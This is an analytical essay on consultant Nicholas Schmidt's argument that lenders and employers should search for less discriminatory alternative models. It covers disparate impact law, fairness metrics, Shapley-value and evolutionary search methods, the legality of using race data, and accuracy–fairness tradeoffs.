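# Nicholas Schmidt on searching for less discriminatory alternative models

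## The legal test and Schmidt's case for a search

Banks, employers and insurers use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a policy. Nicholas Schmidt, a statistical consultant, argues that before using a model, an organisation should search for others that predict about as well but do less harm to women, racial minorities and other groups that discrimination law protects. Such a model is usually called a less discriminatory alternative, or LDA, and Schmidt thinks organisations that search for one will almost always find one.

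Schmidt studied economics and business and leads the artificial intelligence practice at BLDS, LLC, a Philadelphia firm that advises companies and regulators on statistical questions in law, according to a speaker biography from the National Fair Housing Alliance. BLDS also set up a software company, SolasAI, whose product many BLDS clients use to find fairer models, according to FinRegLab's *SolasAI*, a short company profile. Schmidt, its founder, was chief executive in 2022 and chief technology officer by April 2025. SolasAI advertises LDA search among its tools in a sponsored listing with the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, so Schmidt has a direct commercial interest in the practice he recommends. His work also gives him an inside view of much of the industry, since BLDS's clients include lenders representing over 70% of the credit cards issued in the United States, according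 to *Beyond Measurement*, a set of workshop slides (Schmidt, 2022).

### The three steps

US law distinguishes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A lender commits it by using race, or a near-perfect proxy for race, as an input to a credit model. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule or model disadvantages a protected group. Where the law recognises disparate impact claims, the rule or model is unlawful if it is unjustified or if an LDA would serve equally well.

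Schmidt, Siskin and Mansur (2018), in *How Data Scientists Help Regulators and Banks Ensure Fairness*, illustrate this with the FICO score, a widely used US credit score. Black and Hispanic Americans have lower scores on average, so a lender that relies heavily on the score will offer fewer of them credit. But the score predicts default well, so its use is probably lawful unless an equally well-justified model with less impact is available.

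The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). In that case the Supreme Court rejected an employer's intelligence tests and education requirement because the employer had not shown that they were a reasonable measure of job performance. In 1991 Congress wrote a fuller test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) summarises it, the burden of proof moves back and forth:

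1. The employee shows, often with statistics, that a policy or practice has a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The employee can still win by showing that there was a less discriminatory and equally effective alternative, which the employer declined to adopt.

*Griggs* was decided at the second step. Schmidt's argument is about the third, which the plaintiff must prove in court without having built the model and perhaps without ever having seen it. Proving that a viable alternative exists "can be complicated and expensive", according to *Trump's Executive Order*, a defence of the doctrine by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

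Similar tests apply outside employment. In *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Schmidt and his BLDS colleague Bryce Stephens list the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for consumer credit and the Fair Housing Act for housing alongside Title VII. Their list has no federal statute specific to insurance. They also write that credit and employment modelers leave out race, ethnicity and sex, but that insurance modelers do so only "to some extent". Federal support for the doctrine has also weakened. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains that an April 2025 order aims to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

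### Measuring a disparity

Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the protected group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's, so here it is 45/60, or 0.75. An AIR of 1.0 means parity. The marginal effect is the difference between the two rates, here 15 percentage points. The same marginal effect can correspond to quite different AIRs. A 15-point gap between 95% and 80% gives an AIR of 0.84, while the same gap between 20% and 5% gives 0.25.

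Neither measure suits a continuous outcome, such as an interest rate or a credit score. For those, analysts use the standardised mean difference, which is the protected group's average minus the comparison group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If the protected group's average credit score is 30 points lower and the standard deviation is 100 points, the result is −0.3.

The best-known threshold is an AIR of 0.80, often called the four-fifths rule. *A responsible machine learning workflow with focus on interpretable models*, a 2020 paper by Gill, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, traces it to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination. The agency treats an AIR that is below 0.80 and statistically significant as initial evidence of discrimination, which the employer must then rebut. The lender in the example, with an AIR of 0.75, would miss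 this threshold if it were an employer. But the threshold is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies, not a law, and it's unclear whether it applies to measures other than the AIR.

A threshold like this is necessary because, with a million applicants, almost any difference is statistically significant, even one too small to matter. In 2018, bank regulators had not said what threshold they used. Schmidt, Siskin and Mansur usually suggested thresholds of 0.80 or 0.90 for the AIR and −0.3 for the standardised mean difference, which they multiply by 100 and write as −30.

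A search also needs a measure of how well a model predicts. A common one is the AUC. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

### The company as plaintiff and defendant

In a lawsuit, the two sides divide the three steps between them. Schmidt and Stephens assign all three to the company or the consultants it hires. The review they describe usually takes place after development and before deployment. It starts from the baseline model, which the organisation has built and would use if it did not search for alternatives. The reviewers have data on race, ethnicity and sex, which the modelers worked without.

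The reviewers begin as a plaintiff would, by comparing outcomes across groups. If the gap is material, they take the defendant's role and ask whether the model serves a legitimate business need. At a bank it nearly always does, since the bank's model governance staff have already established that the model predicts default well enough. The reviewers still check each variable and remove any that lacks a sufficient business justification. Then they return to the plaintiff's role and look for a model that is less discriminatory but "similarly predictive".

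That phrase is looser than the "equally effective" alternative in Holland & Knight's summary of Title VII. Schmidt and Stephens give an invented example in which an algorithm tries two credit-score cutoffs. The first sorts 75% of borrowers correctly, with an AIR of 0.65, and the second sorts 73% correctly, with an AIR of 0.79. They think giving up two percentage points of accuracy for the higher AIR is likely to be worthwhile. A company can make that trade voluntarily, but a defendant in court could argue that 73% is not as effective as 75%.

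Schmidt and Stephens argue that machine learning makes the third step easier because it gives modelers more to adjust. With a traditional statistical model, they say, the only option is to add or drop variables. If one credit score drives most of the disparity, for example, the bank can look for a different score that contributes less to it. With a machine-learning model, modelers can also keep a variable and weaken the influence of its correlation with race, or they can change the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training that control how an algorithm learns. Changing these settings shifts the predictions slightly, and Schmidt and Stephens have found a less discriminatory model this way in "many (but not all) cases."

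The contrast with traditional models is overstated. Ridge regression, which dates from 1970, has a tuning setting too, and a modeler can transform or combine variables in any regression. Still, more flexible models do seem to give a search more candidates.

A year earlier Schmidt had presented the same complexity as a problem. In a 2018 paper for a conference tutorial, he and his colleagues say that finding an alternative is relatively easy with traditional models, because the modeler can calculate each variable's contribution to the disparity and act on it. That procedure doesn't work for machine learning, because a variable may be harmless with one set of predictors and cause a sudden jump in disparity with another. The modeler therefore has to test combinations, and 30 variables already allow over a billion of them (2 to the power of 30). Regulators feared that banks would never find the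 resources for this, and that machine learning might then turn out more discriminatory than the methods it replaced. Schmidt and his colleagues proposed that "AI is used to fix AI" by automating the search.

The two versions are compatible, because a very large space of possible models probably contains better ones and also can't realistically be explored by hand. The argument needs inexpensive computing and some reason to think that the better models exist.

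### Many good models

Schmidt argues for a search because of model multiplicity, the existence of many models that predict about equally well but decide individual cases differently. For example, two models might each classify 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly. If their mistakes fall on entirely different people, they disagree about 200 applicants. Since the models are equally accurate, the lender can choose between them on other grounds, such as which one turns away fewer people from protected groups.

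Gill and colleagues connect this to the falling cost of computation. Modelers could once test only a handful of alternatives before the delay became unacceptable, but they can now train and test many. Gill and colleagues argue that some of these models are likely to combine high predictive performance with low discrimination.

That last step is an inference, and multiplicity alone doesn't guarantee it. The 200 applicants in the example could be spread so that different people get loans but every group's approval rate, and therefore the AIR, stays the same. For a search to succeed, the good models must also differ in their effect on groups. That depends on the data, and there are formal limits on what any search can achieve.

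### When fairness measures conflict

Schmidt and Stephens take seriously another objection, that nobody can say what the search should aim at. They cite a tutorial by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that collected 21 definitions of fairness, and a 2017 result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on three of the most popular. The first is calibration, which means that among people whom a model gives a 20% risk of default, 20% of the men and 20% of the women default. The other two are balance conditions. Borrowers who repay should have the same average risk score in both groups, and so should borrowers who default.

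Algebra shows why the three conditions conflict. Let p be a group's default rate, a the average score of its defaulters and b the average score of those who repay. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its default rate, so p = pa + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to p(1 − a + b) = b. Balance requires a and b to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different default rates, the equation can hold for both only when b = 0 and a = 1, meaning the model predicts perfectly. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or default rates are equal, and lenders can rarely count on either.

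Equal approval rates, or statistical parity, also conflict with these conditions when default rates differ. Credit analysts have still tended to focus on parity, which the AIR measures. Parity is therefore in effect the working definition of fairness, at least for the first step of the legal test.

Schmidt answered the objection again, more bluntly, in his 2022 slides under the heading "The Measurement Problem as Pretext". He argued that organisations should use common sense and existing public policy to choose a measure, that there is rarely one "correct" model, and that doing better is preferable to doing nothing.

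I think this is a good answer to someone who cites the conflict as a reason to keep the baseline model unexamined. It is less helpful to someone comparing two candidates, because they need to choose a measure before they can say which is "better". In the 2020 paper, Gill and colleagues trained two kinds of model on US mortgage data to predict which borrowers would get a high-priced loan. The first wrongly flagged 31.5% of the Black borrowers who did not have such a loan, and 15.0% of the white ones. The second, which was more accurate overall, wrongly flagged 29.5% and 12.0%. The second model made fewer mistakes about Black borrowers, but the ratio of their error rate to that of white borrowers rose from 2.10 to 2.45, and their AIR fell from 0.776 to 0.743. (For women the AIR rose slightly, from 0.948 to 0.955.) Gill and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated data, and they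 write that which model is truly fairer in that case "is a policy question".

### How often does a search succeed?

Schmidt's strongest claim, also in the 2022 slides, is that because there are many good models, "we almost always can find" specifications that reduce discrimination while keeping a good model. He supports this with one example from practice. He does not report, in the slides or in the 2018 and 2019 papers, how many searches his firm has run, how many failed, or how much the successful ones reduced disparity and accuracy. Client confidentiality may well explain the omission, but readers are left to rely on the word of someone who sells the search. The 2020 paper doesn't provide this evidence either, since it tested models for disparities but did not search for alternatives.

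"Almost always" is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because any reduction in discrimination counts. A model that raises the AIR from 0.75 to 0.76 would be a success, even though a 15-point gap in approvals had barely narrowed. In independent research on hiring, Zhang et al. (2023) concluded that machine learning is unlikely to resolve adverse impact in employee selection but may help find incremental improvements.

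## How to run the search

Schmidt's 2022 slides list six steps for reducing discrimination, from choosing data to monitoring a model in use. Schmidt and Stephens give more detail on the steps in the middle. Together they suggest roughly this order of work for a lender:

1. Limit the data that modelers can draw on, and check each variable for legal, ethical and reputational risk and for a business justification.
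2. Build the baseline model without data on race, sex or other protected characteristics.
3. Measure the model's disparities at the cutoff the lender will really use to approve and refuse people.
4. If a disparity is material, generate candidate models by changing the variables or the hyperparameters.
5. Retest the candidates for accuracy and disparity.
6. Choose a model and document the choice.
7. Monitor the model after deployment.

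The first step takes judgment, because a variable can predict default well and still be a bad reason to refuse someone a loan. Schmidt and Stephens discuss a study of a German online retailer, whose customers were 30% less likely to default if their email addresses contained their names. Applicants could game this variable by opening a new email account. It may also stand in for having a job, since work addresses usually contain names, in which case it penalises employed people who apply from a personal address. US lenders must also tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and learning that their email address lacked their name would not help them improve their credit.

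Step 3 requires data that lenders often lack. Outside mortgage lending, they may not collect applicants' race or ethnicity, so analysts usually estimate it from surnames and addresses.

The retest in step 5 should use data that was not used to build the models, because among several hundred candidates, a few will look fair on any one sample by luck. Gill and colleagues, for example, set aside 39,662 of their 200,000 mortgages for testing. The retest should also cover every protected group, since a change that helps Black applicants may hurt women.

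For step 7, Schmidt singles out "usage drift". He presumably means that a company starts using a model on products or customers it wasn't built for, so the original disparity tests no longer apply.

### Removing and adding variables

In the simplest search, the modeler removes one variable, retrains the model, records its accuracy and AIR, then puts the variable back and repeats the process with the next. *Machine Learning* (BLDS, Discover Financial Services and H2O.ai, 2020), a white paper to which Schmidt contributed, explains why this often fails. A machine-learning model may have dozens or hundreds of variables, each with a small effect on the disparity, so removing two or three rarely reduces it much.

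Schmidt and his co-authors recommend a more targeted method in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox et al., 2021). The modeler first estimates how much each variable contributes to the predictions and to the disparity. The modeler then removes variables that have low importance but contribute heavily to the disparity, and adds important variables that contribute less to it.

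Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to make these estimates. A Shapley value measures how far one variable moves one applicant's prediction from the average prediction. It is the variable's average effect when variables are added to the model one by one, in every possible order. In a model that uses only income and missed payments, if income lowers an applicant's predicted default risk by 4 points when added first and by 2 points when added second, its Shapley value is −3.

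An applicant's Shapley values add up to the difference between that applicant's prediction and the average prediction. So the gap between two groups' average predictions also divides neatly among the variables. Writing φⱼ for the Shapley value of variable j:

gap = Σⱼ (average φⱼ for Black applicants − average φⱼ for white applicants)

Here is an invented model with four variables. It gives Black applicants an average default risk 5 percentage points higher than white applicants.

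| Variable (invented data) | Average size of its effect on a prediction, in points | Contribution to the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Months at current address | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Prepaid mobile phone | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The address and phone variables are better variables to remove than missed payments. They have little effect on most predictions, but together they account for 2.6 of the 5 points. Someone who looked only at the last column would remove missed payments first and lose the model's best predictor.

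Now suppose that people who move often also tend to have prepaid phones, so the two variables carry much of the same information. If the modeler drops one, the retrained model relies more heavily on the other:

| Model (invented data) | AUC | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All four variables | 0.780 | 5.0 |
| Without months at address | 0.779 | 4.7 |
| Without prepaid phone | 0.779 | 4.8 |
| Without either | 0.776 | 2.6 |
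| Without either, plus rent payment history | 0.781 | 2.4 |

Removing both variables together nearly halves the gap, and adding rent payment history recovers the lost accuracy. A modeler who only removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

Correlation can also make Shapley values misleading. When two variables contain the same information, Shapley values tend to split its importance between them. Each variable then looks less important than the information is, so removing both may reduce accuracy more than the modeler expected. Hall and colleagues suggest treating strongly correlated variables as a single group when explaining a model's predictions, and the same grouping would help in a search.

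Shapley values are only a guide to which models to try, for two further reasons. They measure how much a variable changes predictions, not how much it improves them. They also divide up a gap in average scores, while the AIR depends on the share of each group that passes the cutoff. The modeler therefore still has to retrain each candidate and measure its accuracy and AIR directly.

By 2020, BLDS had software called ConsilienceML that used Shapley values in this way. According to the white paper, it quickly converges on less discriminatory models that still predict well, but the paper gives no figures.

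### Changing the hyperparameters

Many machine-learning credit models consist of a large number of decision trees. Each tree sorts past borrowers into small groups and assigns a risk to each group. The hyperparameters include the number of trees, how many times each tree may split the borrowers, and the minimum group size.

Such technical settings can affect who gets a loan. Suppose a lender's data include 120 people with short credit histories who always paid their rent and rarely defaulted. If the smallest permitted group is 200, the algorithm has to combine them with other people who have short histories, and it assigns them all a high risk. If the minimum is 100, the algorithm can separate them, and similar applicants may fall below the lender's risk cutoff and get loans. If many of those applicants are Hispanic, the AIR for Hispanic applicants rises.

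The same change could also let the algorithm isolate a high-risk group in which Hispanic borrowers are overrepresented, which would lower the AIR. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which effect will be larger, so the modeler has to try many settings.

Hall and colleagues use a multi-objective evolutionary search, which automates the trial and error. They don't describe their algorithm, but searches of this type generally work as follows:

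1. The program creates a population of random recipes, each a set of variables and hyperparameters, and trains a model from each.
2. It scores every model on accuracy and on disparity.
3. It discards any model that another model beats on one score and at least equals on the other.
4. It breeds new recipes from the survivors, for example by combining the variables of one with the hyperparameters of another, and makes small random changes.
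5. It trains and scores the new models, and repeats the cycle until the results stop improving.

The search is "multi-objective" because it keeps the accuracy and disparity scores separate instead of merging them into one. The models that remain at the end form a Pareto frontier, meaning that the search found no model that is better than any of them on one score without being worse on the other.

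Hall and colleagues chart the results of one search, showing several models that perform about as well as an example lending model and have less disparate impact. None of them uses protected-class data as an input. This is the most direct evidence in Schmidt's co-authored work that a search can succeed. But it is a single search, and Hall and colleagues describe the starting model only as a "realistic lending model", without identifying the lender or the data, so outsiders can't repeat the search or tell how typical its results are.

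Other researchers have had some success with similar methods. *AWS releases code to help reduce bias in machine learning models*, from Amazon Science, describes how Amazon researchers reduced bias by tuning hyperparameters alone. They plotted accuracy against unfairness for two kinds of tree-based model and for neural networks. *Selecting For Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2025 research poster, recommends comparing whole families of models early on, as a low-effort way to improve fairness before any fine-tuning.

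### SolasAI's patent application

Schmidt and three colleagues filed a provisional patent application on reducing algorithmic bias in 2021, and SolasAI has a full US application with the same title, filed in August 2023. The claims in the full application cover a different technique from the two above. According to the examiner's summary, reproduced in IP Author's *Methods for Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias Discrimination, Proxy Discrimination and Disparate Impact*, the method starts with a trained tree-based model, a minimum accuracy and one or more protected classes. It then finds the branches that cause the largest disparities, or that best separate one group from another, and prunes them. One version prunes them in sequence and checks accuracy and disparate impact on unseen data each time.

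The examiner rejected all 20 claims as obvious on March 5, 2026, mainly because of an earlier application from the lending-software company ZestFinance, *Systems and Methods for Generating Gradient-Boosted Models with Improved Fairness* (Budzik, Kamkar and Ward, 2022). The rejection was still the latest step in the case in mid-April 2026. It isn't final, so SolasAI can amend its claims or argue against it.

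### Is it lawful to use data on race and sex?

All of these methods require some data on race or sex, if only to measure disparities. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally prohibits lenders from using such characteristics in a credit decision. Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, calls it a paradox that a company must ignore protected characteristics to avoid disparate treatment but must consider them to avoid disparate impact.

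Schmidt and his co-authors say that a lender may not give the model an applicant's race as an input but may use data on race to test a finished model. Hall and colleagues think that searches over variables and hyperparameters are natural extensions of traditional practice, and so are "likely to be subject to less concern".

Using protected-class data in training is harder to classify, and the advice in Schmidt's co-authored work has changed. In 2019 Schmidt and Stephens listed adversarial de-biasing as an option. This method trains two models together, one that predicts default and another that uses those predictions to estimate each borrower's race or sex. The training rewards the first model for predicting default accurately and penalises it when the second model's estimates are good. The resulting credit model produces scores that reveal little about race, and it doesn't need an applicant's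 race as an input once it is in use. But the 2020 white paper advised that regulators were unlikely to accept methods that explicitly consider protected status in training, and Hall and colleagues repeated the advice in 2021.

Hall and colleagues add that such methods may be infeasible, because most lenders may not collect data on race. But a lender that can estimate race well enough to calculate an AIR can use the same estimates in training, so the case against adversarial de-biasing has to be a legal one.

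Training a model on race data may not be meaningfully different from using the data to choose among finished models. Suppose a lender trains 1,000 models without data on race and picks the one with the highest AIR. Adversarial training, which uses race data during training, could in principle have produced exactly the same model. Applicants would then face the same rule under either method, and that rule would not use their race as an input.

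In an evolutionary search, no single model trains on race data, but the disparity scores determine which models are used to produce the next generation. Over many generations, the race data shape the result much as they would in training. The pruning in SolasAI's patent application goes further by using group data to edit a trained model directly.

Still, the distinction has some practical value. A lender that only selects among candidate models can show that a modeler with no access to race data could have built every one of them. It can also give a business justification for each variable. Adversarial training makes it harder to show why any part of the model is the way it is. The selection defence is strongest when the lender chooses among a few ordinary models, and weaker when group data guide thousands of rounds of search.

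Excluding race from the model may also harm Black borrowers. *Selecting For Less Discriminatory Algorithms* found that including race as an input reduced their denial rates. This can happen when a variable such as a short credit history predicts default less well for one group than for another, because a model that includes race can adjust for the difference. But a lender that used such a model would be committing the plainest form of disparate treatment.

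Some critics would object to selection as well. They would argue that a lender that chooses between models based on their racial effects has made a decision because of race, whatever the models' inputs were. The natural precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates scored high enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate impact case.

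The usual reply relies on timing. The New Haven firefighters in *Ricci* had already taken the exam, and some lost promotions they had earned. When a lender compares models before deployment, no applicant has a result to lose, and the chosen model then applies the same rule to everyone. The Court said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of all races. This reply is persuasive for a new model, but less so when a lender replaces a model already in use, because some people the old model would have approved will now be refused.

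A second reply is that disparate impact law already requires the comparison. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" if reasonable effort would uncover an equally accurate one with less disparate effect. Finding out whether such a model exists requires looking at results by group.

For credit, this second reply has recently become much weaker. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, published a rule, effective July 21, that removed disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already told Congress it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A memo explaining why a lender preferred one model for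 its racial effects could conceivably count as such evidence.

However, courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports that the CFPB itself contrasts the Act with the Fair Housing Act, which does permit disparate impact claims. Mortgage lenders therefore still have a legal reason to compare models by group.

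### Errors to avoid

In his 2022 slides, Schmidt lists measuring disparities at a 50% cutoff as a pitfall. That cutoff is a common preset in machine-learning software, but no lender would approve people with a 50% chance of default. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose predicted risk is below 10%, and that 70% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants qualify. The AIR is 0.70. At a 50% cutoff, perhaps 99% and 97% would pass, for an AIR of 0.98. The analyst would report almost no disparity, even though the lender turns away about half of the Black applicants and 30% of the white applicants.

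Another pitfall is putting "garbage or risky data" into a model. Schmidt asks in particular how lenders use non-standard data, for example in second-look models, which rescore applicants the main model refused. Data that a lender uses only to approve more people carry less risk than the same data in the main model, where they can also cause refusals.

Schmidt also warns against running "the cool new de-biasing algorithm" without asking what it does and whether it is legal. For example, reject option classification, which is available in free software, changes decisions near the cutoff in favour of the disadvantaged group, so two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their race. Other tools are lawful but try to equalise error rates between groups instead of approval rates. According to the white paper, this will often mean fewer loan offers to protected groups.

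Finally, the credit model may be only a small part of what Schmidt calls a "model system". Before the model scores anyone, the lender has decided where to do business and whom to target with advertising, and only some of those people have applied. Suppose a lender has 10,000 potential customers who are Black and 10,000 who are white. Its marketing reaches 20% of the Black group and 40% of the white group, and half of the people it reaches apply. The credit model approves 57% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, so its AIR is 0.95, well above the usual thresholds. The lender makes 570 loans to Black customers and 1,200 to white customers. Finding a credit model that raised the AIR to 1.0 would add only 30 loans to Black customers.

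## Choosing a model and deciding when to stop

A search leaves the lender with a set of candidates and a choice. Suppose one search produced these models:

| Model (invented data) | AUC | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.780 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.779 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.776 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.770 | 0.86 |
| E | 0.765 | 0.90 |

The baseline and Model C are easy to reject, because A beats the baseline on both measures and B beats C on both. The other four, A, B, D and E, form the Pareto frontier. Beyond A, every gain in AIR lowers accuracy. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky point out that a developer who has reached the frontier can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another.

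Schmidt uses the frontier to describe a company that wants to reduce bias but competes on accuracy, where a small drop in accuracy may lead to large relative losses. His solution is to "do the best the organization can do". That rules out the baseline and C but leaves A, B, D and E open, because each has the highest AIR available at its level of accuracy. A lender that refuses to lose any accuracy must pick A, with an AIR of 0.77. If it accepts an AUC 0.001 below the baseline's, it can pick B, with an AIR of 0.83.

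### Setting a tolerance

Schmidt thinks a 0.001 increase in AUC shouldn't decide which model to use. His list of pitfalls includes assuming that such an increase is meaningful and getting too attached to the chosen model.

Sampling error is one reason to agree. Suppose a lender tests its models on 20,000 past loans, of which 1,000 defaulted. An AUC of 0.78 then has a standard error of about 0.009 by a standard formula, so another 20,000 loans might easily give 0.77 or 0.79. Two models tested on the same loans share most of this sampling error, so the difference between them can be estimated more precisely. But even if their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is about 0.003, which is three times the gap between B and the baseline.

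This argument is weaker for a large lender. With a million test loans and 50,000 defaults, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.0004, so a gap of 0.001 is probably real. The lender then has to estimate what the gap costs. Suppose it makes 50,000 loans a year and loses $6,000 on each default. If B raises the default rate from 4.00% to 4.02%, the lender has ten more defaults a year and loses another $60,000. It can weigh that loss against its profits and the higher AIR, but it can't sensibly weigh 0.001 of AUC against them. The AUC also depends on how well a model ranks people far from the cutoff, whose loan decisions won't change, so two models with the same AUC can have different default costs.

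Schmidt's slides don't specify how large a drop in accuracy matters, and the answer will vary between lenders. A lender should at least set its tolerance before it sees the candidate models, so that it can't choose a tolerance that protects the model it already prefers. National Mortgage News' *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* reports that Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the online lender Upstart, objected to a tolerance of zero, which would require exactly equal performance regardless of uncertainty.

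### Putting a price on disparity

Another approach is to decide how much accuracy a given reduction in disparity is worth. Schmidt and Stephens describe a training method that does this, which they call regularization. As the model learns, it compares each gain in prediction with any increase in disparate impact, and looks for a different path if the gain is too small. (In machine learning the word more often means a penalty on complexity.)

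Their example is the pair of credit-score cutoffs mentioned earlier, 600 (75% accuracy, AIR 0.65) and 700 (73%, 0.79). They don't give a formula, but a simplified version of the method would score each cutoff like this:

score = accuracy − λ(1 − AIR)

Here λ is the weight given to disparity. The first cutoff scores 0.75 − 0.35λ and the second scores 0.73 − 0.21λ, so the second scores higher when 0.14λ is greater than 0.02, or when λ is above about 0.14. At that weight, the lender would accept a loss of one percentage point of accuracy to raise the AIR by 0.07. Since Schmidt and Stephens favour the second cutoff, they implicitly put λ above 0.14. The second cutoff's AIR of 0.79 is still below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

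The direction of the example is unusual, because a stricter cutoff normally lowers the AIR of a group with lower average scores. If white applicants' scores average 700 and Black applicants' scores average 670, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, raising the cutoff from 600 to 700 lowers the AIR from about 0.90 to 0.76. A lender that wanted a higher AIR would usually loosen its cutoff and have to accept more defaults.

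The same score can help a lender choose among finished models, which avoids the legal problem of using race data in training. With AUC in place of accuracy, model A in the first table scores highest if λ is below 0.05, B scores highest between 0.05 and 0.2, and E scores highest above 0.2. D is on the frontier but never scores highest, because B or E beats it at every λ. Yet D is the right choice for a lender that needs an AIR of at least 0.85 and wants to lose as little accuracy as possible. That lender should set a minimum AIR and choose the most accurate model that meets it.

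### Two mortgage models from 2020

The mortgage test that Schmidt and his co-authors published in 2020 shows how hard it is to describe a single tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. One model was a boosted set of decision trees, constrained so that, for example, a higher debt-to-income ratio could never lower the predicted chance of a high-priced loan. The other was an explainable neural network, built from small sub-networks whose effects an analyst can plot. A borrower got the favourable prediction if the model estimated the chance of a high-priced loan at 20% or less.

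| Model | AUC | Black–white AIR | Female–male AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained boosting model | 0.814 | 0.776 | 0.948 |
| Explainable neural network | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.955 |

Neither model beats the other on all three measures, and a lender that looked only at sex would have seen no tradeoff at all.

The change in the AIR for women may be due to chance. The test data included 8,301 women and 13,166 men, which gives that AIR a standard error of about 0.007, the same size as the change. The change for Black borrowers is probably real, because it is nearly three times the standard error of their AIR, which is 0.012.

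But comparing two models can't show that higher accuracy *causes* a lower AIR for Black borrowers. These two used different algorithms. The boosting model also relied heavily on the size of the loan relative to the property's value, while the network spread its weight more evenly and gave more weight to income. Any of these differences might explain the result. The comparison also doesn't show what other models could achieve. Nobody looked for a third model, which might have had the network's AUC and an AIR of 0.80.

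### Do better models exist?

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that searches linear models exhaustively. These models multiply each variable by a weight, add up the results and approve applicants whose total is high enough. The method finds the weights that minimise a chosen disparity, such as the largest gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused. It either returns a less discriminatory model or certifies that no linear model can reduce the disparity while meeting the lender's needs.

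Gillis and colleagues define those needs by two error rates. An alternative must not refuse a larger share of the applicants who would repay than the baseline does, or approve a larger share of those who would default. Accuracy alone would be too weak a test because the two errors can lose the lender different amounts. Suppose a lender earns $250 in interest on a good loan and loses $1,000 on a bad one. Its baseline wrongly refuses 60 good borrowers and wrongly approves 40 bad ones, while an alternative wrongly refuses 40 and wrongly approves 60. Both make 100 mistakes, but the alternative earns $5,000 more in interest and loses $20,000 more to defaults, leaving the lender $15,000 worse off.

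They also reject methods that produce a lottery among several models. A lottery may look good on average, but a refused applicant could keep applying until it gave a different result.

Gillis and colleagues found less discriminatory models across several prediction tasks on real consumer-finance datasets, which supports Schmidt's view that better models are common. An evolutionary search can't provide the certificate, so when it fails, nobody knows whether no better model exists or the program missed one. However, the certificate doesn't cover tree-based models, neural networks, or what a lender could achieve with new variables.

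Some training methods target disparity directly. *Selecting For Less Discriminatory Algorithms* cites earlier work in which its own team applied one of these, distribution matching, to mortgage models. Racial disparities in approvals fell by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants fell by 20%, with no loss of accuracy. These gains are larger than most retraining experiments have found, but a lender would have to accept the legal risk of using protected-class data in training.

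A lender might still argue that different default rates make a tradeoff inevitable. Black et al. (2024), who also argue for searching, accept that there are technical limits to how far redistributing errors can reduce disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) derives one such limit. In a simple version of its measure, a model's utility is the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, so a perfect model scores 1.

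If two groups of 1,000 applicants have repayment rates of 90% and 80%, a perfect model approves 900 people in the first group and 800 in the second. The way to equalise the approval rates with the smallest loss of utility is to refuse 100 of the 1,700 good borrowers, all from the first group, which lowers utility from 1 to about 0.94. Real credit models score far below 0.94, and any lender whose baseline scores 0.94 or less could, in principle, have a model with equal approval rates and no loss of utility.

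This holds only in principle, because the calculation assumes that someone knows in advance who will repay. Laufer and colleagues say that a realistic model can't reach every point the mathematics allows. Their result shows that different default rates alone don't rule out a better model, but it doesn't show how to find one. They also prove that deciding whether a better model exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory model. Being unable to find the single best model is therefore a poor reason not to look for a better one.

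### Improvements that vanish on new data

A model may look better only by chance. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true AIR of 0.75, and measures each with an independent error of about 0.02. The highest measured AIR will typically be 0.80, just enough to meet the four-fifths threshold. On the next set of applicants, that model's AIR will be about 0.75.

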